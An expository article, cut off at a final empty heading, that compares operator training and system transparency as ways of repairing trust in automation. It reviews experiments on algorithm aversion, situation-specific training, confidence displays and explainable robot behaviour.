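# Repairing broken trust in automation: operator training compared with system transparency

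## What broken trust in automation is and where the two remedies come from

Automation is technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Its operators, the people who work with it, have to decide how far to rely on it, and they often trust it less after seeing it make a mistake. They may then switch off an autopilot, ignore an alarm or overrule a forecast even when the machine does the job better than they would. Researchers who study trust repair look for ways to restore that trust.

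*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report on military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that some researchers suggest repairing a breakdown in trust by "providing situation-specific training to operators" or by "increasing the transparency of the system". Situation-specific training teaches operators to recognise the situations in which a system is reliable or unreliable. Transparency is information beyond the system's output about what it is doing, why, its level of confidence and what it predicts will happen next. An explanation is the part that covers why.

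The sentence has a single citation, to de Visser, Pak and Neerincx (2017), in *Trust Development and Repair in Human-Robot Teams*. This is a two-page paper from the companion proceedings of a robotics conference, and its authors present it as "a call to the field". They sketch the beginnings of a framework, pick urban search and rescue as the example domain, and list topics that need research, such as how to measure trust and how it develops over the long term. The abstract reports no experiment and mentions neither training nor transparency. So the citation supports the words "some researchers suggest" and nothing stronger. (All three authors returned to the subject with four colleagues in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (2020).)

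Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that drew on research about trust between people as well as trust in machines, had already suggested using both interfaces and training to tell operators what a system does, how it works and what its designers built it for. But they were writing about keeping trust appropriate in general, rather than repairing it after a failure. They also warned that making the information available would not be enough, because it has to suit the way people form trust.

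*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines a trust violation as any act by an autonomous system, intentional or not, that lowers a person's trust in it, and trust repair as an act by the system to raise that trust again. This definition includes a robot's apology or promise but excludes training courses, because people give them. Comparing the two remedies therefore requires a broader definition that includes anything anyone does after a violation to restore trust. Results vary even for repair by the system. The same paper cites a 2022 literature review that found no consistency in the effects of repair, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) still describes the findings on which strategy works best as mixed.

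### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the act of accepting the system's output or leaving a task to it. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller completely and still work by hand, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Higher trust scores on a questionnaire therefore don't show whether anyone uses the system better.

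Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. Suppose a camera system for spotting obstacles is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, and a quarter of its working hours are foggy. Overall, it is right about 86 percent of the time. An operator who trusts it at that average level in all weather trusts it too little on clear days and far too much in fog. Lee and See use the word "specificity" for how closely trust follows such differences, whether between parts of a system or from moment to moment.

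Miscalibrated trust tends to lead to one of two errors. Over-reliance means accepting outputs that one should reject, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a road-closure sign. Lee and See describe a more serious case, in which the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting outputs that one should accept. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch, arrives twenty minutes late and shrugs it off. If a GPS device made the same mistake, many drivers would be reluctant to use it again in a similar situation.

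A remedy that raises trust indiscriminately can replace one of these errors with the other. In a flight simulator experiment that Konaev and colleagues describe, all 25 pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert, although every other engine reading was normal. The shutdowns were somewhat defensible, according to a note in the same report, because the simulated aircraft was a Boeing 747, which can keep flying after losing an engine, so shutting one down was the less serious mistake to risk. It is harder to excuse the pilots for also missing 55 percent of the failures that the automation did not flag.

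In *Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted the sources of an operator's trust into three layers. They reviewed 127 studies in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, and included only experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, personality and culture. Situational trust depends on present circumstances, such as stress, workload and the nature of the task. Learned trust comes from experience with automation, including instruction and training.

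Situation-specific training acts on learned trust, not situational trust, despite the similar names. The training covers conditions that affect the machine, such as fog, an unusual target or a sensor at the edge of its range, while situational trust depends on the operator's circumstances. Learning in a course that the camera fails in fog changes an operator's learned trust. An operator who accepts every alert without checking because three other tasks are waiting is responding to circumstances, and might do the same after an excellent course.

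Training also doesn't always move learned trust in the right direction. Konaev and colleagues report that it can make operators less complacent, because they learn how often the system is right, or more complacent, because familiarity makes them less attentive. They count training among the causes of the over-trust behind the 2003 incidents in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

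### How trust breaks

In the usual account, operators start out expecting too much of the system, see it make an error, and then lower their opinion of it more than the error justifies. Konaev and colleagues give this account and cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues for the last step.

There were five studies, with 2,367 participants in all. People forecast either how well business school students had done in their programme or how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model, built from the same kinds of information, made the same forecasts. In four of the studies the researchers randomly assigned participants to see how the model had performed, how a human had performed, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine a cash bonus. (The human was usually the participant, and in one study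 another person.)

Humans made 15 to 29 percent more error than the model in forecasts about the students and 90 to 97 percent more in the airline rankings. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across all five studies, 741 participants watched both forecasters. Although 83 percent of them saw the model outperform the human, the group was still among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing a human make larger errors did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose the human.

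Participants in the largest study had high initial expectations. Those with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6.0 exactly right.

It is less clear than the usual account suggests whether people then underrated the model. Participants in that study who had watched the model still expected it to get about 15 states exactly right, more than twice the true number. In the first student study, those who had watched it thought that 28 to 37 percent of its forecasts fell within five percentiles of the truth. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, the real figure was about 18 percent. On these measures, seeing the errors made people's estimates more accurate, but they were still too optimistic. They were too harsh only about its average error on the airline task, which they guessed was 5.8 to 6.5 ranks when it was actually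 4.3 or 4.4.

People bet money on the worse forecaster, often while believing it was worse. Among participants in the largest study who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right, 63 percent of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. This matters for any remedy that works by correcting beliefs, because those beliefs may not be driving the choice.

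These participants were students and online workers making a single all-or-nothing decision, not trained operators with a machine they use every day. Not everyone abandons an algorithm that errs, either. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites a 1998 experiment on logic problems in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" than from a human, even after they had seen the system err. A rival explanation for the aversion comes from later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, this work suggests that people favour human forecasters because they will accept a higher chance of very bad forecasts for a higher chance of very good ones. That fits poorly with the 2015 data, in which participants in every condition where the question was asked rated the model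 as more likely than the human to be perfect.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) provides better evidence of how trust changes from one moment to the next. In the study, 75 adults viewed a series of pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not by how much.

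A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and a right one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. Earlier experiments had found the same imbalance when failures were rare. In a 1992 experiment, which Yang and colleagues summarise, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pump failed twice in 50 trials. Their trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply at each fault.

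By the 2021 averages, it takes roughly three good recommendations to make up for one bad one. This can be a reasonable response, because simple counting can produce the same ratio. If an operator has seen a system get three answers right out of four, they might estimate its reliability at 75 percent. One more right answer would raise that estimate by five points, to 80 percent (four out of five), while a wrong one would lower it by fifteen, to 60 percent (three out of five).

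The size of the fall in trust depended on factors unrelated to the quality of the advice, which is better evidence of a real bias. When participants had first picked the right picture and the aid then recommended the wrong one, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own.

Over the whole session, though, trust followed reliability. It ended at 56.6 with the 70 percent aid, 73.8 with the 80 percent aid and 81.6 with the 90 percent aid. The size of each adjustment did not differ significantly between the groups, so trust in the less reliable aids ended lower because they failed more often. But a capable system may not regain trust unaided if its operators can stop using it. The participants could not switch the aid off, so they kept getting recommendations after every failure and seeing that most of them were right. An operator who has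 stopped using a system sees no such successes, and the mistrust can then last indefinitely.

### Three positions

Dietvorst and colleagues wrote that their research "has little to say about how best to reduce algorithm aversion" in people who have already seen an algorithm err. They noted that transparency might make people more comfortable with an algorithm, but could also make it obvious that the algorithm will err.

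After mentioning the two remedies, Konaev and colleagues cite a competing view from a 2017 article on soldiers' trust in autonomous systems. According to that article, a system has to offer enough value that people feel it is "worth forgiving when it fails". Konaev and colleagues add that in an organisation like the military the operator's forgiveness may not be decisive, since safety protocols determine whether a faulty system goes back into use.

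There are three positions on how to repair trust. Advocates of training argue that operators abandon a system entirely because they don't know what causes its errors, and that teaching them to recognise the situations where it fails lets them keep relying on it elsewhere. Advocates of transparency argue that no course can anticipate every failure, so operators need to see what the system is doing, and why, when they decide whether to accept its output. Those who put performance first argue that people return to a system that is useful enough and right often enough, and that training and explanations do little to restore trust in one that isn't.

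## The case for training operators on the situations in which a system fails

The case for training is that it helps operators interpret a system's errors. Someone who believed a system was nearly perfect and then watched it fail can't tell whether the error was a fluke, a weakness in one kind of situation or a sign that the whole system is unsound. Giving up on the system is a crude but understandable response. An operator who already knows that a camera system does badly in fog can attribute an error in those conditions to the fog. Because the error is no surprise, it doesn't feel like a betrayal or give the operator a new reason to switch the camera off in clear weather.

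Training people's trust in machines is an old idea. In 1997 Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues published *Trust in decision aids*, which combined a model of trust with a training strategy. Operators who learn the situations in which a system fails can keep using it in the others. The earlier camera system is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, or about 86 percent overall, since there is fog a quarter of the time. Suppose its operator, working by eye, is right 80 percent of the time in any weather. If the operator switches the camera off for good after a bad night, accuracy falls from 86 to 80 percent. If the operator instead uses the camera in clear weather and works by eye in fog, accuracy rises to about 91 percent.

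This only works if the operator is better than the camera in fog. If fog cut the operator's accuracy to 50 percent, the camera would still be the better guide, and a course that taught people to distrust it there would make their decisions worse. This is a realistic possibility. *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, a 2017 report by Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a 2015 experiment with software that advised people on keeping aircraft apart. Even the version that the experimenters called unreliable resolved the conflict without creating a new one 80 percent of the time, and people did better with it than with no software. A good course therefore has to compare the system's performance with the operators' in each situation, not just list the situations where the system does worst.

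Giving operators an overall reliability figure is no substitute for training them on the situations in which a system fails. Woroch and colleagues cite a 2002 laboratory study in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as it was supposed to be right, for example 80 percent of the time. On a choice between two options, a person who accepts 80 percent of such an aid's advice at random will be right 68 percent of the time: 64 percent from accepting good advice (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 percent from rejecting bad advice (0.2 × 0.2). A person who accepted all of it would be right 80 percent of the time. To do better than that, the person has to reject advice mostly when it is wrong, and an overall figure doesn't show when that is.

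Two of the experiments on training, both on air traffic, tested this idea by teaching people to recognise the situations in which a system would do badly. Others let trainees see a system fail, or only warned them not to expect too much of it. All of them trained people before the failures that mattered, so they are better evidence on whether training can protect trust than on whether it can rebuild trust already lost.

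### Telling operators where reliability drops

In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003), air traffic controllers watched a real-time simulation for conflicts between aircraft, with the help of an automated detection tool. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group received a small amount of training beforehand that taught them the tool would do worse in those scenarios.

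The trained controllers trusted the tool less in free flight, as the argument implies, but their overall performance was no better. They reported more of the real conflicts but also more false ones, so they had become more willing to report a conflict without getting better at telling which were real. This may still be useful in air traffic control, because a missed conflict can do far more harm than a false alarm. But a general reminder to be careful might have had the same effect.

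They were also more likely in general to accept the tool's judgments without question, according to a new questionnaire on how they had used its information. Advocates of training would expect this even though the controllers had just learned about one of the tool's weaknesses, because controllers who know where the trouble lies can relax everywhere else. Masalonis notes that accepting the tool's judgments was generally the right thing to do. But the advocates' explanation holds only if the extra acceptance came mainly from normal traffic, and a general measure can't show whether it did.

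Controllers who trusted the tool more also accepted its judgments more unquestioningly, but only in the untrained group. Trained controllers may have based their decisions on the situation rather than on their general feeling about the tool. Alternatively, the briefing may have lowered their trust ratings but done little to change their habits.

In a more revealing test, Woroch and colleagues asked sixteen volunteers at a Federal Aviation Administration research centre, all new to the task, to reroute simulated flights around storms. In each scenario, the volunteers had four minutes to reroute five aircraft, each with six open routes. A formula scored every route on weather, congestion and delay. In eight of the ten scenarios, a software tool recommended either one or three routes for each flight.

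The quality of the tool's advice depended on which of two algorithms it was using and which way the traffic was flying, both of which participants could see before a scenario began. Algorithm X gave good advice on eastbound flights from San Francisco to Denver and poor advice on westbound flights from New York to Chicago. Algorithm Y did the reverse. When the tool offered a single route, it chose the best one available for four of the five flights if the algorithm suited the direction, and for none of them if it did not. All sixteen participants knew that the tool's quality would vary. Eight also saw three slides describing the pattern, and they kept a reference card.

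In the scenarios without the tool, the two groups scored about the same, which suggests that they were equally good at the task. With the tool, the effect of training depended on how busy people were. The researchers controlled this with two side jobs, reporting congested sectors and dealing with incoming messages. In quiet scenarios each job came up four times, and training made no difference to the routes people chose. In busy scenarios each came up ten times, and the trained group scored significantly higher. Average scores for both groups lay between 4,000 and 4,300 points, so the improvement was modest, at most about 7 or 8 percent. It was not statistically significant when quiet and busy scenarios were combined.

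Woroch and colleagues explain the pattern by how much time people had to check. Anyone could look up a route that the tool had not recommended, but the details took three seconds to appear. When the tool had recommended one route per flight, looking up the other five for every aircraft took at least 75 of the 240 seconds. People in the quiet scenarios had time to do much of this, so they could work around poor advice. People with twenty side jobs had to decide quickly whether to accept a recommendation, and it helped to know in advance whether it was likely to be good. If this explanation is right, situation-specific training should help most in jobs where operators can't check each output.

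The trained participants also calibrated their reliance more closely to the tool's quality. On a ten-point scale, the sixteen participants together rated their reliance at 4.1 when the tool was unreliable and 6.5 when it was reliable, and the difference was larger in the trained group. This better calibration came with better decisions, at least under pressure.

It is still a small experiment, with eight novices in each group and a pattern much neater than most real systems have. The researchers also deliberately gave participants no way to switch the tool off, so that everyone would keep seeing its advice. That makes the results easier to interpret, but the experiment therefore did not test the claim that matters most for broken trust, that trained operators will keep using a system that untrained ones would abandon.

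The training also included an explanation of how the system works. Participants learned from the slides that each algorithm had its strengths because its developers had consulted the airline dispatchers and air traffic staff who handled flights in one direction. An advocate of transparency could therefore claim part of the credit.

### Letting trainees see the system fail

Being told that a system can fail is different from seeing it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this difference in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check whether the aid was right by looking up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

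The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half the students but stayed silent during two of the ten faults for the other half. Students in the second group had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter reviewed the records with them, so they knew what the aid had missed.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to react before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced such misses during practice. This is strong evidence that a vague warning isn't enough.

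The advantage didn't last. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22 percent of the students who had started with only a warning failed to react, compared with 18 percent of the others. The warning-only group had learned about as much from one miss on the job as the others had from practice. The value of the training therefore depends on how much harm that first miss would do. It is harmless in a simulation but could kill the crew of a real spacecraft, where the main reason for the training is to prepare them for the first failure.

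The lesson also did not carry over to another kind of failure. At the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students followed it and ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the two groups. Bahner and colleagues compare this with a 2006 experiment from the same laboratory that showed the opposite pattern. Trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults when the aid gave no alarm.

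This result gives some support to the case for training, which needs people to contain their distrust, so that learning about one weakness doesn't make them distrust everything else. These students seem to have done that. However, a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, which Bahner and colleagues also cite, found that distrust of one function spread to others. Containment also has a drawback, because if each lesson applies only to the kind of failure that trainees have met, a course has to include every important kind, as Bahner and colleagues recommend.

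The students learned which part of the aid could fail but not when it would, so this was not situation-specific training. It was also meant to reduce over-reliance, whereas trust repair has to restore lost trust. It succeeded to the extent that students who had experienced misses looked up readings about 19 times a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 for the others. If an operator has already lost trust in a system, more failures in a simulator could easily confirm that bad opinion unless the course also lets the operator see how often the system is right.

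The effects of training may also fade quickly once people see how the automation performs afterwards. In another process-control experiment, researchers trained forty people for three hours with automation that was either fully reliable or 50 percent reliable. They then tested everyone for two and a half hours with automation that was either fully reliable or 60 percent reliable. Participants could choose among six levels of automation, and most chose one that did most of the work but left the decisions to them. The reliability they experienced in training had little effect on their performance or complacency. Reliability during the test mattered more. People performed worse and felt less confident when it was low, and became complacent when it was high.

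This fits the spacecraft simulation, in which the advantage disappeared after one real miss, and the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which trust settled according to the aid's actual reliability over 40 trials. If operators soon form their own view of a system's overall reliability, a course that teaches only the overall level gives them something they would have picked up anyway. Knowledge of particular situations should last longer, because operators may meet an awkward situation too rarely to work out the pattern themselves. That is a reason to prefer situation-specific training, but none of these experiments ran long enough to test it.

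### Lowering expectations

An even simpler approach is to tell operators only that the system is imperfect. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 30 teams flying a simulated drone. Each team had a navigator who planned the route, a photographer who took pictures of targets on the ground, and a pilot who flew the aircraft. The pilot was a member of the research team typing from a script in another room, but the participants who served as navigator and photographer believed it was a computer program with limited language skills.

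The researchers compared the three most effective teams in an earlier experiment with the three least effective. They found that when the artificial pilot failed, teams needed to keep communicating with it until it understood. This suggested that people should expect the pilot to make mistakes but not give up on it, so the researchers designed "calibration training" to produce that attitude.

Ten teams were trained with slides that described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes and malfunctions, and that told them to be persistent. During a practice mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted them to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning. Ten other teams received coordination training, in which the pilot demonstrated coordination by sending and requesting important information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. The remaining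 ten received only the basic instruction. Every team then flew five 40-minute missions, with two failures in each mission after the first. Some were equipment faults, such as a blank display, and others were faults in the pilot, such as failing to understand messages.

Participants rated their agreement with "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale after the first and last missions. Trust held steady in the teams with calibration training, and by the end it was significantly higher than in either of the other groups. This roughly fits the argument for training, which is that people who expect failures do not lose trust in the pilot when they happen.

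However, the training made no significant difference to answers on a longer questionnaire with eight questions about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the training may have changed people's overall impression of the pilot without changing their view of those qualities. They also say that the training worked by lowering expectations. If so, one would expect the trained teams to have trusted the pilot less at the start, but the significant difference the researchers report came only after the last mission.

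Unchanged trust may also not have been the right response. Just before the final questionnaire, the teams went through a simulated cyberattack in which the pilot flew towards an enemy location while sending messages that it was on course. By then it had also twice failed to understand or act on what its teammates told it. An operator who trusts such a pilot as much as before may have become tolerant of its failures without having calibrated trust.

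Calibration training preserved teams' trust in the pilot but did little for their performance. It did not make them better at dealing with the pilot's failures, although this was its purpose. Compared with teams given only basic instruction, teams given coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures, handled targets more efficiently and volunteered more information relative to what they had to ask for. However, they ended up trusting the pilot less than the teams given calibration training. Neither programme helped with equipment faults.

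Some of this may be due to the task. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so teams that distrusted the pilot had no alternative, and Johnson and colleagues note that calibrated trust could matter more where operators have a choice. With ten teams in each group, the experiment could also have missed moderate effects. The trained teams handled targets slightly better than those with only basic instruction, but the difference was not significant.

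The content of the training is at least as likely an explanation. People learned from the slides that the pilot would make mistakes, but not in which circumstances, so teams could excuse each failure afterwards but couldn't anticipate it. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that operators can use knowledge of how an algorithm will behave under particular conditions. Their experiment is weak evidence against situation-specific training because it didn't include any. It is better evidence that people can keep trusting a system without learning to work with it more effectively.

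### Whether familiarity breeds over-reliance

A common objection is that operators who know more about a system watch it less. Konaev and colleagues blamed training for part of the over-trust in the Patriot missile incidents, and the controllers in the 2003 simulation accepted more of their tool's judgments without question after training.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes how good advice can raise an operator's trust and lead the operator to put less effort into checking. As long as the system is reliable, the missing checks do no visible harm, so the operator has reason to cut back further. The more reliable the system, the longer this can go on before anything interrupts it.

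Their first experiment showed that operators can check an automated aid's diagnosis and still miss that it is wrong. In a later version of the spacecraft simulation, 42 engineering students each worked with one of three automated aids. They had learned how to verify the aid's diagnoses, and on average they looked up more than 90 percent of the readings they needed to do so. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading necessary to see the mistake. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas the students who caught the mistake slowed down and studied the data. Of 14 students who had no aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

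Manzey and colleagues compare the students' error to looking without seeing. Training gave the students the habit of checking but did not make them pay attention to what they found. This counts against the view that better instruction will solve the problem, because most of the students who went wrong had followed the correct procedure they were taught.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of studies on both problems, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. It also concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the errors people make by relying on an imperfect decision aid, and that experts are as prone to it as novices.

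"Prevent" is a demanding standard, though. Meeting two silent alarms in practice cut the share of students who overlooked the first real one from 80 to 18 percent, a large improvement but well short of prevention. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures of an aid affected people more strongly than good experience with it did. A course that includes failures can therefore counter complacency in a way that hours of trouble-free practice can't. The objection applies most strongly to training that consists of watching the system succeed. It also applies to courses that cover only some kinds of failure, since the effect on silent alarms did not extend to wrong diagnoses.

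Situation-specific training has its own problem here, because it teaches operators when they can relax. In the camera example, about 14 of every 100 outputs are errors, about 10 in fog and 4 in clear weather. An operator who has learned to distrust the camera only in fog will be on guard for most of these errors, but more than a quarter will occur in conditions the course described as safe, when the operator has the least reason to look. The operator will also be unprepared for any weakness that was unknown when the course was written.

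## The case for showing operators how the system reaches its outputs

Advocates of transparency argue that it can help operators catch failures that their training didn't cover. An operator who can see the reasons for an output may notice that they are bad. Suppose the obstacle-spotting camera reports an obstacle on a clear day and outlines it on the screen. If the outline surrounds the shadow of a bridge, the operator can dismiss the report, even if training didn't cover shadows.

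Seeing how the system reached an output should also help an operator work out what caused an error. A route planner that sends a convoy into a flooded valley may have a faulty method, or may have applied a sound method to an old weather report. The operator can't tell which from the route alone. An operator who can see that the report was old can keep using the planner and check the report's date next time.

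Operators can mistake a correct action for an error when the system doesn't explain it. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that rightly changes course, perhaps to avoid a collision, without informing its operator, who may think the manoeuvre inappropriate and take manual control. For partly unmanned convoys, Konaev and colleagues suggest building in a way to ask the system "what if" questions, because the soldier driving one of the trucks needs to know how it will respond to an obstacle.

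Operators can also use a system's reasons to correct it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three military research programmes, describes a hypothetical planning system that lists the three constraints behind its plan. An operator who knows from intelligence reports that one of them no longer matters can tell the system to ignore it. Without the list, the operator might never realise that a better plan was available.

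Operators have to do more here than remember a rule about fog. The camera in the earlier example is wrong about 14 times in 100. If its display helps the operator catch half of those errors, and the operator never rejects a correct output, accuracy rises from 86 to about 93 percent. That is better than the 91 percent the operator could reach by eye in fog. But the operator is now judging every output, including the 86 correct ones, and wrongly rejecting 8 percent of those would bring accuracy back down to about 86 percent. A display therefore has to help operators tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

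### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sets out one of the main models of what to show operators. It builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together and then project what will happen next. The model gives each step a matching level of information about the system. Level 1 covers what the system is doing, including its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers why, including the constraints on its plan. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain those predictions are.

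Researchers built one display on this model for a simulated robotic mule, which carries supplies for an infantry squad and chooses its own route to a rally point. Level 1 shows the robot's location, goal and remaining resources, along with what it has detected of its surroundings and nearby soldiers. If the robot leaves the direct path, the operator can see the detour. Level 2 adds the main "motivator" behind the robot's plan, such as time or resources, so the operator might learn that the detour is meant to save resources. Level 3 adds the robot's predicted resource use and arrival time. Auras around some icons mark uncertain information.

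An operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues note that someone with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasons.

They also say they do not expect transparency to increase trust, because the aim is calibrated trust. Yet many transparency experiments measure only whether people trust the system more.

### The squad robot and the planner

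In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) tested the mule's display on 60 people, who watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the robot. Each participant used four versions of the display: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without the uncertainty markings, and all three levels with them.

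People understood the robot's reasons better when the display showed its predictions as well as its reasons than when it left the predictions out. They were also better at predicting what the robot would do next. They trusted it more than with either of the simpler displays, and their workload did not change. Adding uncertainty information brought no further benefit. Trust fell slightly but not significantly, and awareness of the robot did not improve. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report the same limit from two experiments, in which more transparency raised trust but uncertainty information did not raise it further.

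This is disappointing only if the goal is more trust, since someone who learns that a robot's readings are doubtful has no particular reason to trust it more. A bigger limitation is that participants mainly had to monitor the robot, so their trust and awareness scores don't show whether they would have overruled it at the right moments.

Two experiments with a system that proposed plans for sending out unmanned vehicles come closer to answering that. College students decided which plans to carry out. In the first experiment, by Mercado and colleagues (2016), the students were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when the display covered all three levels. They took no longer to respond and reported no more workload. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Participants again performed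 best with the most information, which this time included uncertainty, but they took longer to decide.

So uncertainty information can improve decisions, although it did not help people monitoring the mule. This may be because someone choosing whether to carry out a plan can act on a warning that it might fail, while someone only watching a robot has less use for such a warning.

### Showing how sure the system is

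A system's level of confidence matters most when one kind of mistake is worse than another. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), participants searched simulated buildings as fast as they could, with advice from a robot that had surveyed each building first. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but anyone in light armour who met gunmen needed another 20 seconds to recover. Light armour was therefore faster on average only if the chance of gunmen was below 20 percent (3 + 0.2 × 20 = 7), so a person should have worn heavy armour even in a building that was 70 percent likely to be free of gunmen. Participants couldn't have known this if the robot reported only that gunmen were absent. One of the more transparent versions of its display added a bar showing the level of danger.

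*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports the strongest experiment on showing operators a system's changing confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, using a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other half also saw continually updated information about its confidence.

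The pilots with updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. These results fit the argument for transparency well, because pilots can use a fall in the network's confidence to decide which diagnosis to doubt, which they can't do with an overall accuracy figure. The participants were flight instructors, and the evidence comes from their flying performance rather than their feelings about the system.

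Like a course on where a system fails, a confidence display helps operators judge when to rely on the system. The display gives them this information when they need it, so they don't have to recognise the situation themselves. But it depends on the system estimating its own accuracy well. If the camera system misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle because its designers never considered shadows, its reported confidence may stay high. Confidence information is therefore least useful for the unforeseen failures that advocates of transparency most want to catch. To catch those, operators need to see something they can check independently, like the outline on the screen.

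People also misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, while the same rise expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. They cite an experiment in which people made worse choices about basketball bets with probability assessments than with verbal cues. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* reports mixed findings on showing people a model's uncertainty. In one study it cites, showing a model's confidence as a percentage had little effect on reliance when people also saw the model's stated accuracy.

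One principle that Chen and colleagues drew from this literature is that users need specialised training to understand predictions and how a display represents the uncertainty in those predictions. Even the main model of transparency therefore relies on some training.

### False alarms and surprising behaviour

Repeated false alarms can lead operators to reject a system, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, measured trust repeatedly during use and concluded that higher transparency "may mitigate" the effect. This could happen because operators who can see that an alarm rests on weak evidence are less surprised when it is false, and have less reason to doubt alarms that rest on strong evidence. But the finding is tentative and concerns momentary changes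 in trust, so it doesn't establish that operators will respond to the next real alarm.

Kox and colleagues took 82 participants through a virtual military mission with a robot, after teaching them how the robot was supposed to reach its goal. The robot then unexpectedly left the planned path. It gave some participants regular updates on what it was doing and why, and gave others no explanation. The researchers also varied whether the new route turned out better or worse than the original plan.

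Trust fell when the robot changed course without an explanation and held steady when it explained itself. The explanations did not increase workload. An earlier study that Kox and colleagues cite compared several types of explanation and found that giving the reason for a robot's behaviour limited the loss of trust most.

A good or bad outcome, however, affected trust in much the same way whether or not the robot had explained its decision. This weakens the claim that transparency helps people interpret failures. Operators who know the reasons for a sensible decision should be able to make allowances when it turns out badly, so a bad outcome should have reduced trust less when the robot had explained itself. With only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of this kind. It does show that an explanation can stop a surprise from damaging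 trust, but it provides no evidence that an explanation reduces the damage from a bad outcome.

The robot also gave its reasons as it changed course. An explanation that comes only after an error has to repair trust that is already damaged. Kox and colleagues cite a study of automated driving in which explanations strengthened trust when they came before an event rather than after it.

### Advice that is often wrong

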